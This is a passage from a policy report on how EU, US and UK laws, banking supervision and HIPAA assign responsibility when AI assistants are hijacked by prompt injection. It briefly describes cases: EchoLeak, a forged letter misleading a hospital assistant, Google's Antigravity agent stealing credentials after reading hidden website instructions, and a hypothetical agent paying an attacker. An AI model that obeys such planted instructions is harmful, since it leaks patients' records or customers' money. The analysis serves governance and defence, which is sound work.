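The framework is not obviously one-sided despite this membership. CoSAI holds developers accountable for their models' susceptibility to injection, whereas some AI vendors have reportedly dismissed reports of this weakness as someone else's problem. *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong?* (2026), CoSAI's announcement of the framework, plainly repeats that assignment. Hospitals might still have asked for more than documentation, such as a deadline for warning customers about a newly discovered weakness.

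There is little public evidence that anyone has adopted the framework. In a review of its second year, CoSAI (2026) names no organisation that uses it. CoSAI does list a standing group on the framework, and reports that the security group OWASP, the AI Alliance and the Cloud Security Alliance have joined its technical steering committee. *CoSAI Wizards*, a companion tool on the website of Bill Stout, one of the framework's editors, applies draft version 0.7.

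Suppliers' own versions had also not yet appeared when Chuvala wrote in June 2026. The framework's companion website listed planned mappings to services from xAI, Microsoft and Google, but none for Anthropic. Chuvala, a consultant who sells help with such work, therefore wrote an unofficial mapping for Claude.

Chuvala's mapping shows how easily readers can misapply the CoSAI framework. CoSAI's example has five tiers of human intervention, from soft guidance at T1 to emergency shutdown at T5. Chuvala uses the same labels in nearly the reverse order, from approval before every action at T1 to a later audit at T5. If a hospital and its vendor read the tiers in these two different ways, a "T5" event could lead one to shut the agent down while the other waited to review the logs.

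Hospitals may find another approach easier to adopt. HITRUST, an American organisation that certifies security controls, proposes in *Shared responsibility for… AI?* to build on controls that customers can inherit from their suppliers. A hospital would rely on a supplier's certified controls instead of checking each one again. As with cloud audits, this works better for servers and access rights than for a model's resistance to prompt injection.

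CoSAI leaves enforcement, liability and the duty to put things right to law, contracts and organisations' own policies. A vendor that neglects its assigned task faces no penalty under the framework, so the hospital has to write any remedy into the contract. Rossini (2026) finds in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that the law on AI agents still has essential gaps in liability, especially for model developers.

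## Whom do general AI and cybersecurity laws regulate?

Unlike CoSAI's framework, laws can force a vendor or a hospital to act, but each law covers only some organizations and some failures. Legislators have chosen whom to regulate in three ways. The European Union's AI Act gives duties to nearly every organization in the supply chain, from the model developer to the hospital. Laws in California, New York and Illinois cover only the largest model developers. European and British cybersecurity laws cover essential services, such as hospitals and electricity networks, and some of their suppliers.

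When an ordinary AI assistant is hijacked, the cybersecurity laws usually matter most. The AI Act's security requirements apply only to certain high-risk uses, which exclude most office assistants, and the American AI laws address catastrophes.

### Which uses are high-risk?

A system can be high-risk under the AI Act because it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside safety assessment. Many medical devices do. It can also be high-risk because its intended purpose appears in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a July 2026 law that amended the Act, rewrote the definition of "safety component". Under the amended text, which a law firm has marked up in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), four typical uses sort like this:

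| Use | High-risk? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software that cuts power to a damaged line to protect people | yes | safety component in the supply of electricity |
| Model that scores a loan applicant's creditworthiness | yes | on the list |
| Tool that ranks emergency patients by urgency | yes | on the list |
| Assistant that summarises and drafts staff emails | normally no | not on the list |

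The grid case depends on the software's purpose and on what would happen if it failed. According to the recitals of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software that only improves efficiency does not count. But the amended Act also counts any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

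These two tests can conflict. An agent that balances electricity supply to save money is not sold as a safety device, but its failure could black out a hospital. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the law firm McCann FitzGerald's reading of the European Commission's draft guidelines, describes the infrastructure category as narrow, so providers of such agents will probably argue that it doesn't cover them.

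Credit scoring is classed as high-risk only when it concerns individuals. Models that rate companies or detect fraud are not classed as high-risk. Some listed systems can be exempted if they do only narrow or preparatory tasks and pose no significant risk, but systems that profile people cannot.

A nurse's approval does not take a triage tool out of the class either, because classification under the draft guidelines depends only on the tool's intended purpose, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains.

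The email assistant is harder to classify than it looks, because staff can use a general-purpose product for almost anything. *Regulating AI Agents* reports that the draft guidelines count such a product as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in the instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer is not enough if the other documents suggest such uses are feasible. But the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

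The hospital assistant is probably outside the class too. Sorting patients' messages by urgency resembles triage, but the list covers only emergency triage.

Whether a system is high-risk therefore depends on the decision it is meant to influence, and hardly at all on the data it can read or the actions it can take. An email assistant with access to every patient's record can fall outside the high-risk class. A credit-scoring model that accepts only numbers and has no tools is high-risk, although an attacker could hardly plant an instruction in it. Article 15, the AI Act's main security rule, does not cover EchoLeak, the forged letter in the hospital assistant or a hijacked customer service chatbot at a bank. Apparently none of the five incidents described earlier involved a high-risk system. EU data protection law still applies to all of these products, because the AI Act leaves it in place.

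### Duties along the chain

The provider of a high-risk system, usually the application vendor, has the main security duty. Article 15 requires the system to withstand outsiders' attempts to change its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its weaknesses. Its examples include poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. Prompt injection fits the general wording well, though the article does not name it.

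Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires security measures "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", so a vendor does not break the law merely because prompt injection cannot be eliminated. Article 13 requires the vendor to tell deployers what level of cybersecurity it has tested and what could reduce that level. ETSI's standard only advises developers to share their test findings.

A vendor that builds on another company's model cannot meet these requirements alone. Article 25 therefore requires a written agreement between the vendor and any company that supplies a model, tool or service for the high-risk system. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and help that the vendor needs to comply, but it does not have to specify who pays after an attack.

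Article 25 exempts suppliers of free and open-source components from this duty, unless the component is a general-purpose model. In principle, even the developer of an open-weight model needs an agreement with every vendor that builds the model into a high-risk system, including vendors the developer does not know about. It is hard to see how this will work in practice.

Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. A hospital must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system poses a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the system and tell the provider and the authorities. After a serious incident, such as a death, it must inform the provider immediately and then the authorities. Banks satisfy the monitoring duty by following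 the financial sector's rules on internal governance.

The duty to follow instructions could help with the dispute over permissions that CoSAI leaves open, but only when the system is high-risk. If the vendor's instructions specified an account with only the permissions the system needs, a hospital that granted broader access would probably breach Article 26. If they specified an account that could open every record, the fault would more likely be the vendor's.

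A deployer also becomes a provider, with all of a provider's duties, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, if a hospital sets up its email assistant to rank emergency patients, the hospital becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and the original supplier is no longer that system's provider.

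The original supplier must normally hand over documentation, explain known failure modes and give access for testing. The Omnibus spelled out these duties, but a supplier is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. The draft guidelines give suppliers a strong reason to include this restriction, so the hospital would probably get no help.

Developers of general-purpose models have duties even when nobody uses the model for a high-risk purpose. Article 53 requires them to document the model and give vendors that build on it a good understanding of its capabilities and limits. This information goes to vendors, so a hospital that buys a finished product has no direct claim to it. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that even vendors have few ways to demand more detail than a developer offers.

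Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Their developers must test them with simulated attacks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on. This protection is mainly against theft, because criminals who copied a model's parameters could run it without its safeguards. Preventing theft does not stop someone from misleading the model with a forged letter.

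### When the rules apply

The duties for listed high-risk uses were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postponed them with six days to spare, since it entered into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The main dates are now:

| Date | What applies |
| --- | --- |
| 2 August 2025 | duties of general-purpose model developers |
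| 2 August 2026 | fines for those developers |
| 2 August 2027 | deadline for models on the market before August 2025 to comply |
| 2 December 2027 | duties for high-risk uses on the Annex III list |
| 2 August 2028 | duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

Legislators gave late technical standards as one reason for the delay. A vendor that follows an official European standard can presume it meets the matching legal requirement, but most of these standards do not exist yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk AI, on quality management. Vendors therefore have no official standard for how well a system must resist planted instructions.

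A high-risk system already in use when the rules begin to apply to it is covered only if someone later changes its design significantly. A private bank that installs a credit-scoring model in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design could therefore remain exempt indefinitely. Systems intended for public authorities, presumably including those in many public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

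### Does the Act fit agents?

*Regulating AI Agents* argues that the Act fits agents poorly because it treats an AI system as a product whose limits, risks and responsible parties are settled when it goes on sale. Much of an agent's risk depends on the tools and permissions it receives later. If a hospital connected its assistant to the pharmacy system, a planted instruction could make the assistant alter a prescription, even though the model had not changed.

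Deployers often decide on these connections, but the Act gives them comparatively light duties. Article 9 requires providers to manage risks throughout a system's life, but only risks that they can reasonably reduce through design or by informing users. *Regulating AI Agents* shows how attackers can hijack someone else's agent with the case of Google's coding agent Antigravity, which stole credentials and code after reading hidden instructions on a website. The paper finds that the Act's most specific rules against misuse apply to developers of the most capable models, while companies closer to the user have only general security duties.

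*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) adds that the Act's roles do not clearly cover whoever builds the software around a model. This gap looks small for hospitals because application vendors already count as providers, and so does a hospital that builds an assistant and puts it into service under its own name.

The argument is also weaker for agents in the high-risk class. Article 15 is broad enough to cover a hijacked agent. The provider must build in logging and a way for people to interrupt the system, and the deployer must assign people who are competent to interrupt it. These rules may suit simpler systems better, but they are still useful for agents.

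Developers of the most capable models can also follow a voluntary Code of Practice, which calls for testing a model with tools, as part of an agent, and not only on single questions. However, the four risks it requires all of these developers to assess are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, so a developer could follow the code without testing whether a letter can mislead a hospital's AI assistant.

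*Regulating AI Agents* concentrates on high-risk agents that run on one of the most capable models, because the Act covers these most fully. Most agents in hospital and bank offices will probably run on such a model but not be high-risk. Article 15 does not apply to those agents, which matters more for them than how well its requirements suit agents.

### Laws for the largest developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on companies that earn more than $500 million a year and have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a safety framework and report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

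New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same revenue threshold, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

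SB 53 mainly addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. Developers must report harm from such a catastrophe and some smaller events, such as death or injury resulting from loss of control over a model or theft of its parameters.

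An ordinary hospital data leak meets none of these conditions. Serviceaide's $1.8 million settlement over exposed patient records was less than 0.2% of California's damage threshold, and a loss of privacy is not property damage in any case. Hospitals and most application vendors are also outside these laws because they do not train such large models.

A death would be a harder case. If a planted instruction made an agent cancel a patient's treatment and the patient died, lawyers could argue that the developer had lost control of its model. The developer could reply that the model was working normally and an attacker had manipulated it. The duty to report would fall on the developer, which might not know about the death unless the hospital told it.

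This narrow scope is defensible, since American breach-notification laws already cover stolen patient records and no older law dealt well with the catastrophes that SB 53 describes. A hospital can also learn something about a developer from its safety framework, but plans for preventing biological weapons reveal little about how often the developer's model follows instructions in a forged letter.

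### Laws for essential services and their suppliers

The NIS2 Directive, the EU's general cybersecurity law for important sectors, directly regulates hospitals, energy and water companies, and cloud providers, mostly medium-sized or larger ones. It applies to their AI systems as it does to their other software. Article 21 requires these organisations to manage security risks, including those from their direct suppliers, and to consider each supplier's particular weaknesses. After a significant incident, they must send a first warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report about a month later. Banks instead follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a separate law for finance.

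NIS2 therefore covers much of what the AI Act leaves out. A hospital has to consider the risks of an email assistant before connecting it to patients' records, whether or not the AI Act classes the assistant as high-risk. But the hospital has to examine only its direct suppliers. If it buys from a vendor that uses Microsoft, and Microsoft passes some requests to Anthropic, the hospital has to assess only the vendor. Microsoft has its own NIS2 duties as a cloud provider, but a company that only develops models may have none.

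A hospital's exact duties under NIS2 depend on which member state it is in. Member states had until October 2024 to write the directive into national law, and in May 2025 the Commission formally warned 19 of them that they had not fully done so. In January 2026, the Commission proposed amendments to clarify and simplify the directive.

The Cyber Resilience Act regulates makers of hardware and software sold in the EU, whoever their customers are. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer must report a flaw in its product within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it, and must also inform affected users. From 11 December 2027, it must design products securely, check the components it buys from others, and repair flaws throughout a support period that normally lasts at least five years. The European Commission has published practical guidance to help companies of all sizes with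 these duties (*Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*).

The reporting duty could change how suppliers respond to researchers who find injection attacks. The law defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, which seems to include a model's tendency to obey planted text. If attackers were using such a weakness against real customers, the supplier could not simply reply that it was not responsible. But a researcher's demonstration without real victims would not trigger the duty, so it probably would not have applied to EchoLeak.

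From December 2027, products must also have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when they are placed on the market. Applied strictly, this rule could keep out almost every assistant built on a language model, because prompt injection is a well-known vulnerability that has no fix. Regulators will presumably accept products whose makers have limited the damage an injected instruction can do, but written confirmation of this would help manufacturers.

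The Cyber Resilience Act also has a large gap for AI. It covers online processing that an installed product needs to work, but generally not services that exist only online. An assistant inside an installed office program may be covered, while a similar one on a website generally is not. The Act also excludes medical devices because they have their own rules.

The United Kingdom left the EU before NIS2 was adopted and still relies on its Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, which cover health, energy, water and transport, but not banks. The government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill in November 2025 to update them. The bill as introduced adds data centres and larger managed service providers (companies that run other organisations' IT). It also lets regulators designate a supplier as critical if its failure could seriously disrupt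 an essential service. Regulated organisations would have to give a first warning of an incident within 24 hours and a full report within 72.

The power to designate critical suppliers is the bill's most useful feature for AI, because a regulator could use it on an application vendor that many hospitals depend on. It might also reach a model developer that supplies a regulated cloud provider. The government planned to bring most of the duties into force in stages, through further regulations, and until it does, the 2018 regulations still apply. They require hospitals to report incidents that significantly affect the continuity of a service, so they may not cover a leak of patients' records that doesn't disrupt care.

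### The same leak under each law

Suppose an attacker sends forged letters to several hospitals that use the same assistant and copies out thousands of patients' diagnoses. No treatment is interrupted. The laws would apply roughly as follows:

| Law | Who has a duty | What the duty is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | model developer | document the model for the vendor; Article 15 probably does not apply |
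| SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | nobody | the leak is not a catastrophe |
| NIS2 | hospitals; platform provider, for its own service | manage supplier risks; report the leak if it is significant |
| Cyber Resilience Act | application vendor, if the law covers its product | report the exploited flaw and tell users; from December 2027, repair it |
| UK regulations of 2018 | hospitals | manage security risks; probably no report |

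Regulating the essential service works best for a leak like this because the law applies whatever software caused it. But the hospital cannot repair the assistant, so it helps that the Cyber Resilience Act places duties on the vendor, which can. The two kinds of law therefore complement each other well. Neither requires much of the model developer unless the developer sells the product itself or a regulated customer demands help by contract. The EU leaves compensation for patients to other laws, such as the Product Liability Directive.

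The EU could close much of the gap in the AI Act by applying Article 15 to any system that reads outsiders' text and can open confidential records or take consequential actions. This rule would match the risk of injection much better than a list of purposes does. It would also cover a great many ordinary office products, whose makers would need the security standards that are still missing.

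## What do banking supervisors expect of banks and their AI suppliers?

Banking supervisors are the public authorities that inspect banks and can order them to change their practices. In the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, they hold a bank responsible for the services it buys as well as those it runs. They differ on what a bank must demand of its suppliers and on how far they inspect the suppliers themselves. American supervisors rely heavily on non-binding guidance, while the EU sets contract terms by law and directly oversees the largest suppliers.

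### The American guidance that leaves out language models

On 17 April 2026, three American agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, which is roughly the risk of harm from a model that is wrong or misused. The agencies were the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the OCC, which had fined Capital One over its cloud breach. Bankers usually call the new guidance SR 26-2, after its Federal Reserve number.

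The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that introduced the guidance, defines a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. This covers a program that estimates how likely a borrower is to default, but not a fixed rule that blocks a card after three wrong PINs. The agencies also left out generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving".

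The guidance therefore covers the models that are hardest to hijack with instructions planted in their input, but excludes agents that routinely read messages from unknown senders.

There was a decent reason for the exclusion. Banks normally validate a model by having people who did not build it check its reasoning and compare its estimates with actual outcomes. This works for a model that predicts loan defaults, because borrowers eventually repay or fail to, but works badly for a chatbot whose answers vary and whose developer may replace the underlying model next month. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* accepts that the old framework did not fit language models but objects that the agencies removed it without replacing it.

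The guidance is mild even for the models it covers. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, a small minority of American banks. They also promise not to criticise a bank merely for departing from it, which the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell lists among the main changes. Banks may not fully trust that promise. The 2011 document was also formally guidance, but GAO, Congress's auditor, concluded that it was really a rule, according to American Banker.

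The guidance has a section on models that banks buy. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the agencies hold that the principles "remain applicable" even when a bank cannot validate a supplier's model or get the information it requested from the developer. So the bank remains responsible for managing the risk, but the developer has no matching duty to answer its questions.

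### What still applies to a language model

Supervisors still oversee banks' use of generative and agentic AI, which the April guidance leaves out. Roval AI, an AI vendor, points out that the agencies expect a bank's own policies to govern these tools. The agencies can also act on violations of law and on "unsafe or unsound practices", the traditional legal standard for conduct that endangers a bank.

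That standard has since become harder to use. On 27 August, the OCC and the FDIC told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and limited how far back they may look (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). But a data leak can hurt customers badly without threatening a bank's finances. When an employee of Community Bank put customers' Social Security numbers into an unauthorised AI tool, the bank's parent company expected no material financial effect. An examiner might now struggle to call a similar lapse unsafe or unsound. The Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat has asked regulators to scrap the recent limits, saying they could obstruct oversight of AI-related risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

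Supervisors can separately act on violations of law, and banks have legal duties to protect customers' data. Under security standards that the agencies issued to carry out the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, a bank must choose service providers carefully, require them by contract to protect customers' information, and monitor them where its own risk assessment calls for it. These duties apply whether or not the supplier uses a language model.

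Tolomia (2026), citing Reuters, writes that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now ask about AI in every routine examination and press banks on higher-risk uses such as lending, identity checks and sanctions screening. So far the agencies have mainly gathered facts and have not required particular practices.

### The OCC's "Super Intelligence" framework

On 4 November, the OCC gave its examiners a framework for these conversations, *Super Intelligence* (2026). In practice it covers AI, mostly the generative and agentic kinds that the April guidance left out. The OCC uses "super intelligence", a term that follows a presidential order from September, for everything that American law previously called artificial intelligence, plus the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The title is therefore misleading, since the term does not imply that a system is cleverer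 than people.

The OCC's framework creates no new duties. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework sets no expectations for banks and that they need not use it to assess themselves. However, the framework also says that AI's contribution to a bank's existing risks "should be identified, measured, monitored and controlled", which seems to be an expectation. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) treats the document as a view of what examiners may consider. That reading seems sensible, because few banks will ignore a list of topics that their examiners have read.

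In its framework, the OCC suggests ranking a system's risk by what could happen if it fails, how much authority the bank has given it and how closely people watch it, rather than by how advanced it is. A simple rule-following agent that can start payments could therefore rank above a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts. Morrison Foerster adds other factors, including whether an action can be undone, how sensitive the data is and how broad the system's permissions are. The OCC's risk tiers are only illustrative, so a bank can set its own.

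This ranking fits prompt injection much better than the EU AI Act's list of sensitive purposes does. Four typical bank systems compare roughly as follows:

| System | April model guidance | OCC ranking | High-risk under the EU AI Act? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statistical model that scores loan applicants | covered | depends on how far staff rely on the score | yes |
| Assistant that drafts internal documents | left out | lower | normally no |
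| Language-model agent that makes payments | left out | higher | normally no |
| Simple rule-following agent that makes payments | left out | higher | normally no |

Morrison Foerster reports that examiners may treat an agent's permissions and tools as part of its attack surface, meaning the places where an attacker could get in or do damage. If a payment agent can add new payees but never needs to, that permission is a weakness even if nobody has tricked the agent into using it. A bank may also rehearse suspending its more consequential agents and continuing the work without them.

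Testing may be more frequent, rigorous and independent where more is at stake. Monitoring may cover rare events that could cause material harm as well as average performance. This matters for planted instructions because a single failure barely changes the average. A payment agent that handles 9,999 invoices correctly and follows a forged instruction in the next one is 99.99% accurate, but the bank may still have lost a large sum.

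The OCC groups supplier risk with testing and internal audit under "assurance", its heading for evidence that controls keep working. This grouping makes sense because a supplier's assurances about a model go out of date. According to Morrison Foerster, a bank may adapt its checks when it relies on a continuously updated model, and revisit its privacy analysis when the model or provider changes. Microsoft's decision in January 2026 to switch on Anthropic's models by default was one such change. But the framework is not binding, so it gives a bank no right to advance notice of such changes.

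### Agents that customers bring

The framework also applies to agents that the bank did not buy. Morrison Foerster notes that a bank's plans for handling failures may cover outside agents "that interact through bank channels". CBS News reported that banks have already detected customers' personal agents acting inside accounts.

Suppose a customer asks her AI agent to find a cheaper electricity contract and pay the first bill. If an attacker has planted instructions on a website the agent reads, the agent could use her login to pay the attacker instead. Checking suppliers does not help the bank here, because the bank has no contract with the agent's developer, may not know which model the agent uses, and sees what looks like an ordinary customer.

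The bank controls its own website, app and payment system. It could offer AI agents a separate connection that shows balances but cannot add payees, and hold unusual payments until the customer confirms them on another device. EU payment rules already tie the customer's approval of most online payments to a specific amount and payee, which gives the customer a chance to notice an error. That protection fails if the agent can also read the customer's text messages or operate their phone, because it could then approve its own payment. A ban on agents would be hard to enforce because many of them use an ordinary browser.

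### American rules on suppliers

Third-party risk management means the checks a regulated organisation makes on its suppliers before and during a contract. The main American guidance for banks, issued in June 2023, applies to all their third-party relationships (Reg Report, *Guidance for risk management in third party relationships issued by agencies*, 2023) and leaves them responsible for what they outsource. Michelle Bowman, a Federal Reserve governor, opposed it, partly because she thought small banks needed more practical help.

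The OCC's *2026 bulletins* (2026) show that the agencies proposed new third-party guidance on 11 September and extended the comment period on 13 November. The supervisor of credit unions has joined the proposal, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026). A bank that signs a three-year contract with an AI vendor this winter cannot know which guidance its examiners will use for most of the term.

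The OCC supervises about a fifth of American banks, including the largest. State agencies supervise the other 79%, alongside the Federal Reserve or the FDIC. The state agencies' umbrella group published its own playbook in September, with questions to ask, documents to request and risk tiers (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). The Treasury Department had already issued an AI dictionary and a risk management framework in February, the first two of six planned resources (Kuehner-Hebert, 2026, *New AI Risk Management Guides Can Help Community Banks*). These documents may well help small banks prepare, but they would help more if their risk tiers and evidence requests were the same.

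American supervisors can also examine some suppliers directly. The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets them examine certain services that a supplier performs for a bank as if the bank performed them itself. They have long used this power on core providers, the companies whose software keeps banks' accounts. In May 2026, bank and financial technology trade groups discussed using the Act to hold vendors accountable (Consumer Bankers Association, *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable*, 2026). The Act could plausibly cover a model developer that sells a service directly to banks, but the case is weaker for a developer that only supplies a bank's vendor.

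An American bank must tell its federal supervisor within 36 hours about a computer incident that seriously disrupts its business or probably will. Its service providers must warn it as soon as possible if an incident is likely to disrupt their services for four hours or more. An AI assistant that quietly leaks customers' records without disrupting services would probably trigger neither duty. Under separate guidance from 2005, banks should promptly notify their supervisor when someone gains unauthorised access to sensitive customer information, but that duty begins only once the bank knows about the access.

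### DORA's contract terms

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers and most other financial firms. Under DORA, a bank that buys digital services remains "fully responsible" for meeting its legal duties. The act's definition of a digital service is broad enough to cover a hosted language model that a bank uses continuously, although the act was not written for such models.

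The main practical difference from American guidance is Article 30, which prescribes what a bank's contracts must contain. The longer list applies when a service supports a critical or important function, meaning one whose failure would seriously harm the bank's finances, its services or its compliance with the law. An agent that processes payments would probably qualify, while an assistant that drafts memos probably would not. Several of the terms would matter after a hijacking:

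| Contract term | When DORA requires it | Use to a bank with a hijacked assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where the supplier stores and processes data, with notice before that changes | always | shows where the prompts went |
| Help with an incident, free or at a price agreed in advance | always | gets the supplier's engineers and logs involved |
| Cooperation with the bank's supervisors | always | lets supervisors question the supplier |
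| Whether and how the supplier may subcontract | critical functions | shows whether another company ran the model |
| Measurable service targets | critical functions | gives the bank something to enforce |
| Rights to inspect and audit | critical functions | lets the bank check the supplier's account |
| A transition period after the contract ends | critical functions | gives the bank time to replace the product |

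The service targets are hard to apply to AI because a supplier can promise that a model will be available 99.9% of the time, but not that it will ignore every planted instruction. A bank could ask the supplier to commit to a maximum success rate for an agreed set of attacks and to retest the model after each new version. Article 30 does not require this, and a supplier's standard terms are unlikely to include it.

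DORA also requires banks to report major incidents quickly. The first notice is due within four hours of the bank classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after the bank learns of it. An update is due within 72 hours of the first notice, and a final report within a month of the update. A malicious break-in that could expose data may count as major even if every service keeps running, so banks should have to report more leaks under DORA than under the American 36-hour rule. But they depend on their suppliers to notice many of these leaks, and Article 30 sets no deadline in hours for a supplier's first warning.

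### Supervising the suppliers themselves

DORA also lets the EU's three financial supervisory authorities designate a supplier as critical and oversee it directly. One of them leads the oversight and can demand documents, inspect premises and recommend changes. A supplier that refuses to cooperate with requests or inspections can face daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover. A supplier may decline a recommendation if it explains why, but national supervisors can then, as a last resort, make banks suspend or stop using its service.

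The first list of critical suppliers, published in November 2025, included 19 companies, among them AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and SAP. OpenAI and Anthropic were not on it. Google and Microsoft also train models, but they presumably qualified because so many banks depend on their clouds. The authorities update the list every year, and DORA requires them to count indirect reliance too. A developer that banks reach only through Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud could therefore qualify later.

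Direct oversight would suit such a developer, because a flaw in one model can affect many banks at once and no single bank can inspect the model properly. But the overseers may not have the right tools, because they would need new expertise to judge a model's resistance to planted instructions. Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *Banks Are Embracing AI* that European and American supervisors are scrutinising AI agents and banks' ability to recover from serious disruptions.

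The United Kingdom has a similar regime for "critical third parties", whose detailed rules took effect in January 2025. The Treasury can designate a supplier if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The supplier must then test its resilience and report serious incidents to the financial regulators and the firms it serves. The duty to report to firms is valuable because a bank would not have to negotiate for it.

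But the regime applies to a company only once the Treasury designates it. In January 2026, a year after the rules took effect, Parliament's Treasury Committee found that the Treasury had not yet designated any company, and urged it to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. British banks remain responsible for their own resilience whether or not their suppliers are designated.

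### Can a small bank get the evidence?

A small bank can get some of the evidence that supervisors want, but rarely the part that concerns the model. It usually buys from an application vendor or its core provider, and may have no contract with the developer at all. Its likely sources are these:

| Evidence | Where a small bank can get it |
| --- | --- |
| What the assistant may read and do | its own settings and the vendor's documentation |
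| Security of the servers | the platform provider's audit reports |
| How well the bare model resists planted text | the developer's published test results, if any |
| How well the finished product resists it | tests by the vendor or the bank |
| Warning before the model changes | the vendor, if the contract promises it |
| What went wrong inside the developer's systems | whatever the developer chooses to share |

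Developers' published tests are useful, but they do not cover the bank's own product, with its instructions, data and tools. A large bank can employ people to attack the product before customers use it, but a bank with 60 employees probably cannot, and it has little leverage to make a large developer do it.

Banks depended on essential suppliers before language models existed. In November 2025, the OCC's *Request for Information Regarding Community Banks' Engagement With Core Service Providers* asked how small banks' difficulties with these suppliers affected their ability to compete. Model developers add to this dependence. In *The Mythos Moment and What It Means for Banking*, the Consumer Bankers Association asks what happens when a critical AI provider changes its model, suffers a cyberattack or becomes hard to replace. A bank cannot fully answer that question without the provider's help.

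Michael Hsu, while acting head of the OCC, observed that most responsibility for faulty AI fell on the companies using it rather than its providers. The ABA Banking Journal reports that he suggested cloud computing's shared-responsibility model as a possible framework. This framework would help divide duties for servers and accounts, but it works worst for the AI model's behaviour, which is where small banks most lack evidence.

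Shared testing looks more promising, because one competent test of a widely sold banking assistant would be worth more than hundreds of banks sending the same vendor a questionnaire. The trade groups in the Consumer Bankers Association's report want regulators to support standards and certification, which could fund such tests and spread the cost. A certificate would have to name the model version and expire when the developer replaces it, or banks would be relying on tests of a product they no longer use. Supervisors could also share more of what they learn when they examine a supplier, although the confidentiality of supervisory information is a difficulty, according to the same report.

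Until then, a small bank's best option is to buy products that need less evidence. It can let an assistant answer questions about opening hours and draft letters for staff to check, but give it no access to payments until an independent tester has checked the version customers would use.

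## Who answers for patient data and AI agents in hospitals?

No regulator routinely examines American hospitals' technology as the OCC examines a bank's. Hospitals' main security duties come from the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), a 1996 law. Its rules make a hospital responsible for protecting its patients' data and also place duties on companies that handle the data for it. These rules work reasonably well when data leaks from a supplier's servers, but they leave much more unresolved when an AI agent does something harmful. Hospitals, doctors and AI companies disagree about who should be responsible in that case.

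### When an AI supplier becomes a business associate

HIPAA applies to health insurers, nearly all hospitals and their "business associates", which are companies that create, receive, store or transmit identifiable patient information on a hospital's or insurer's behalf. A supplier that does this is a business associate even if its contract doesn't say so or it never looks at the records. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which enforces HIPAA, counts a cloud company that stores encrypted records as a business associate even if the company has no key to read them.

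Subcontractors that handle the data are business associates as well. The hospital signs an agreement with its application vendor, the vendor signs one with its own suppliers, and so on down the chain. Whether the model developer is part of that chain depends on where the prompts go:

| How the hospital uses the model | Business associates |
| --- | --- |
| Vendor's product that sends prompts to the developer's servers | vendor and developer, plus any cloud company that hosts the data |
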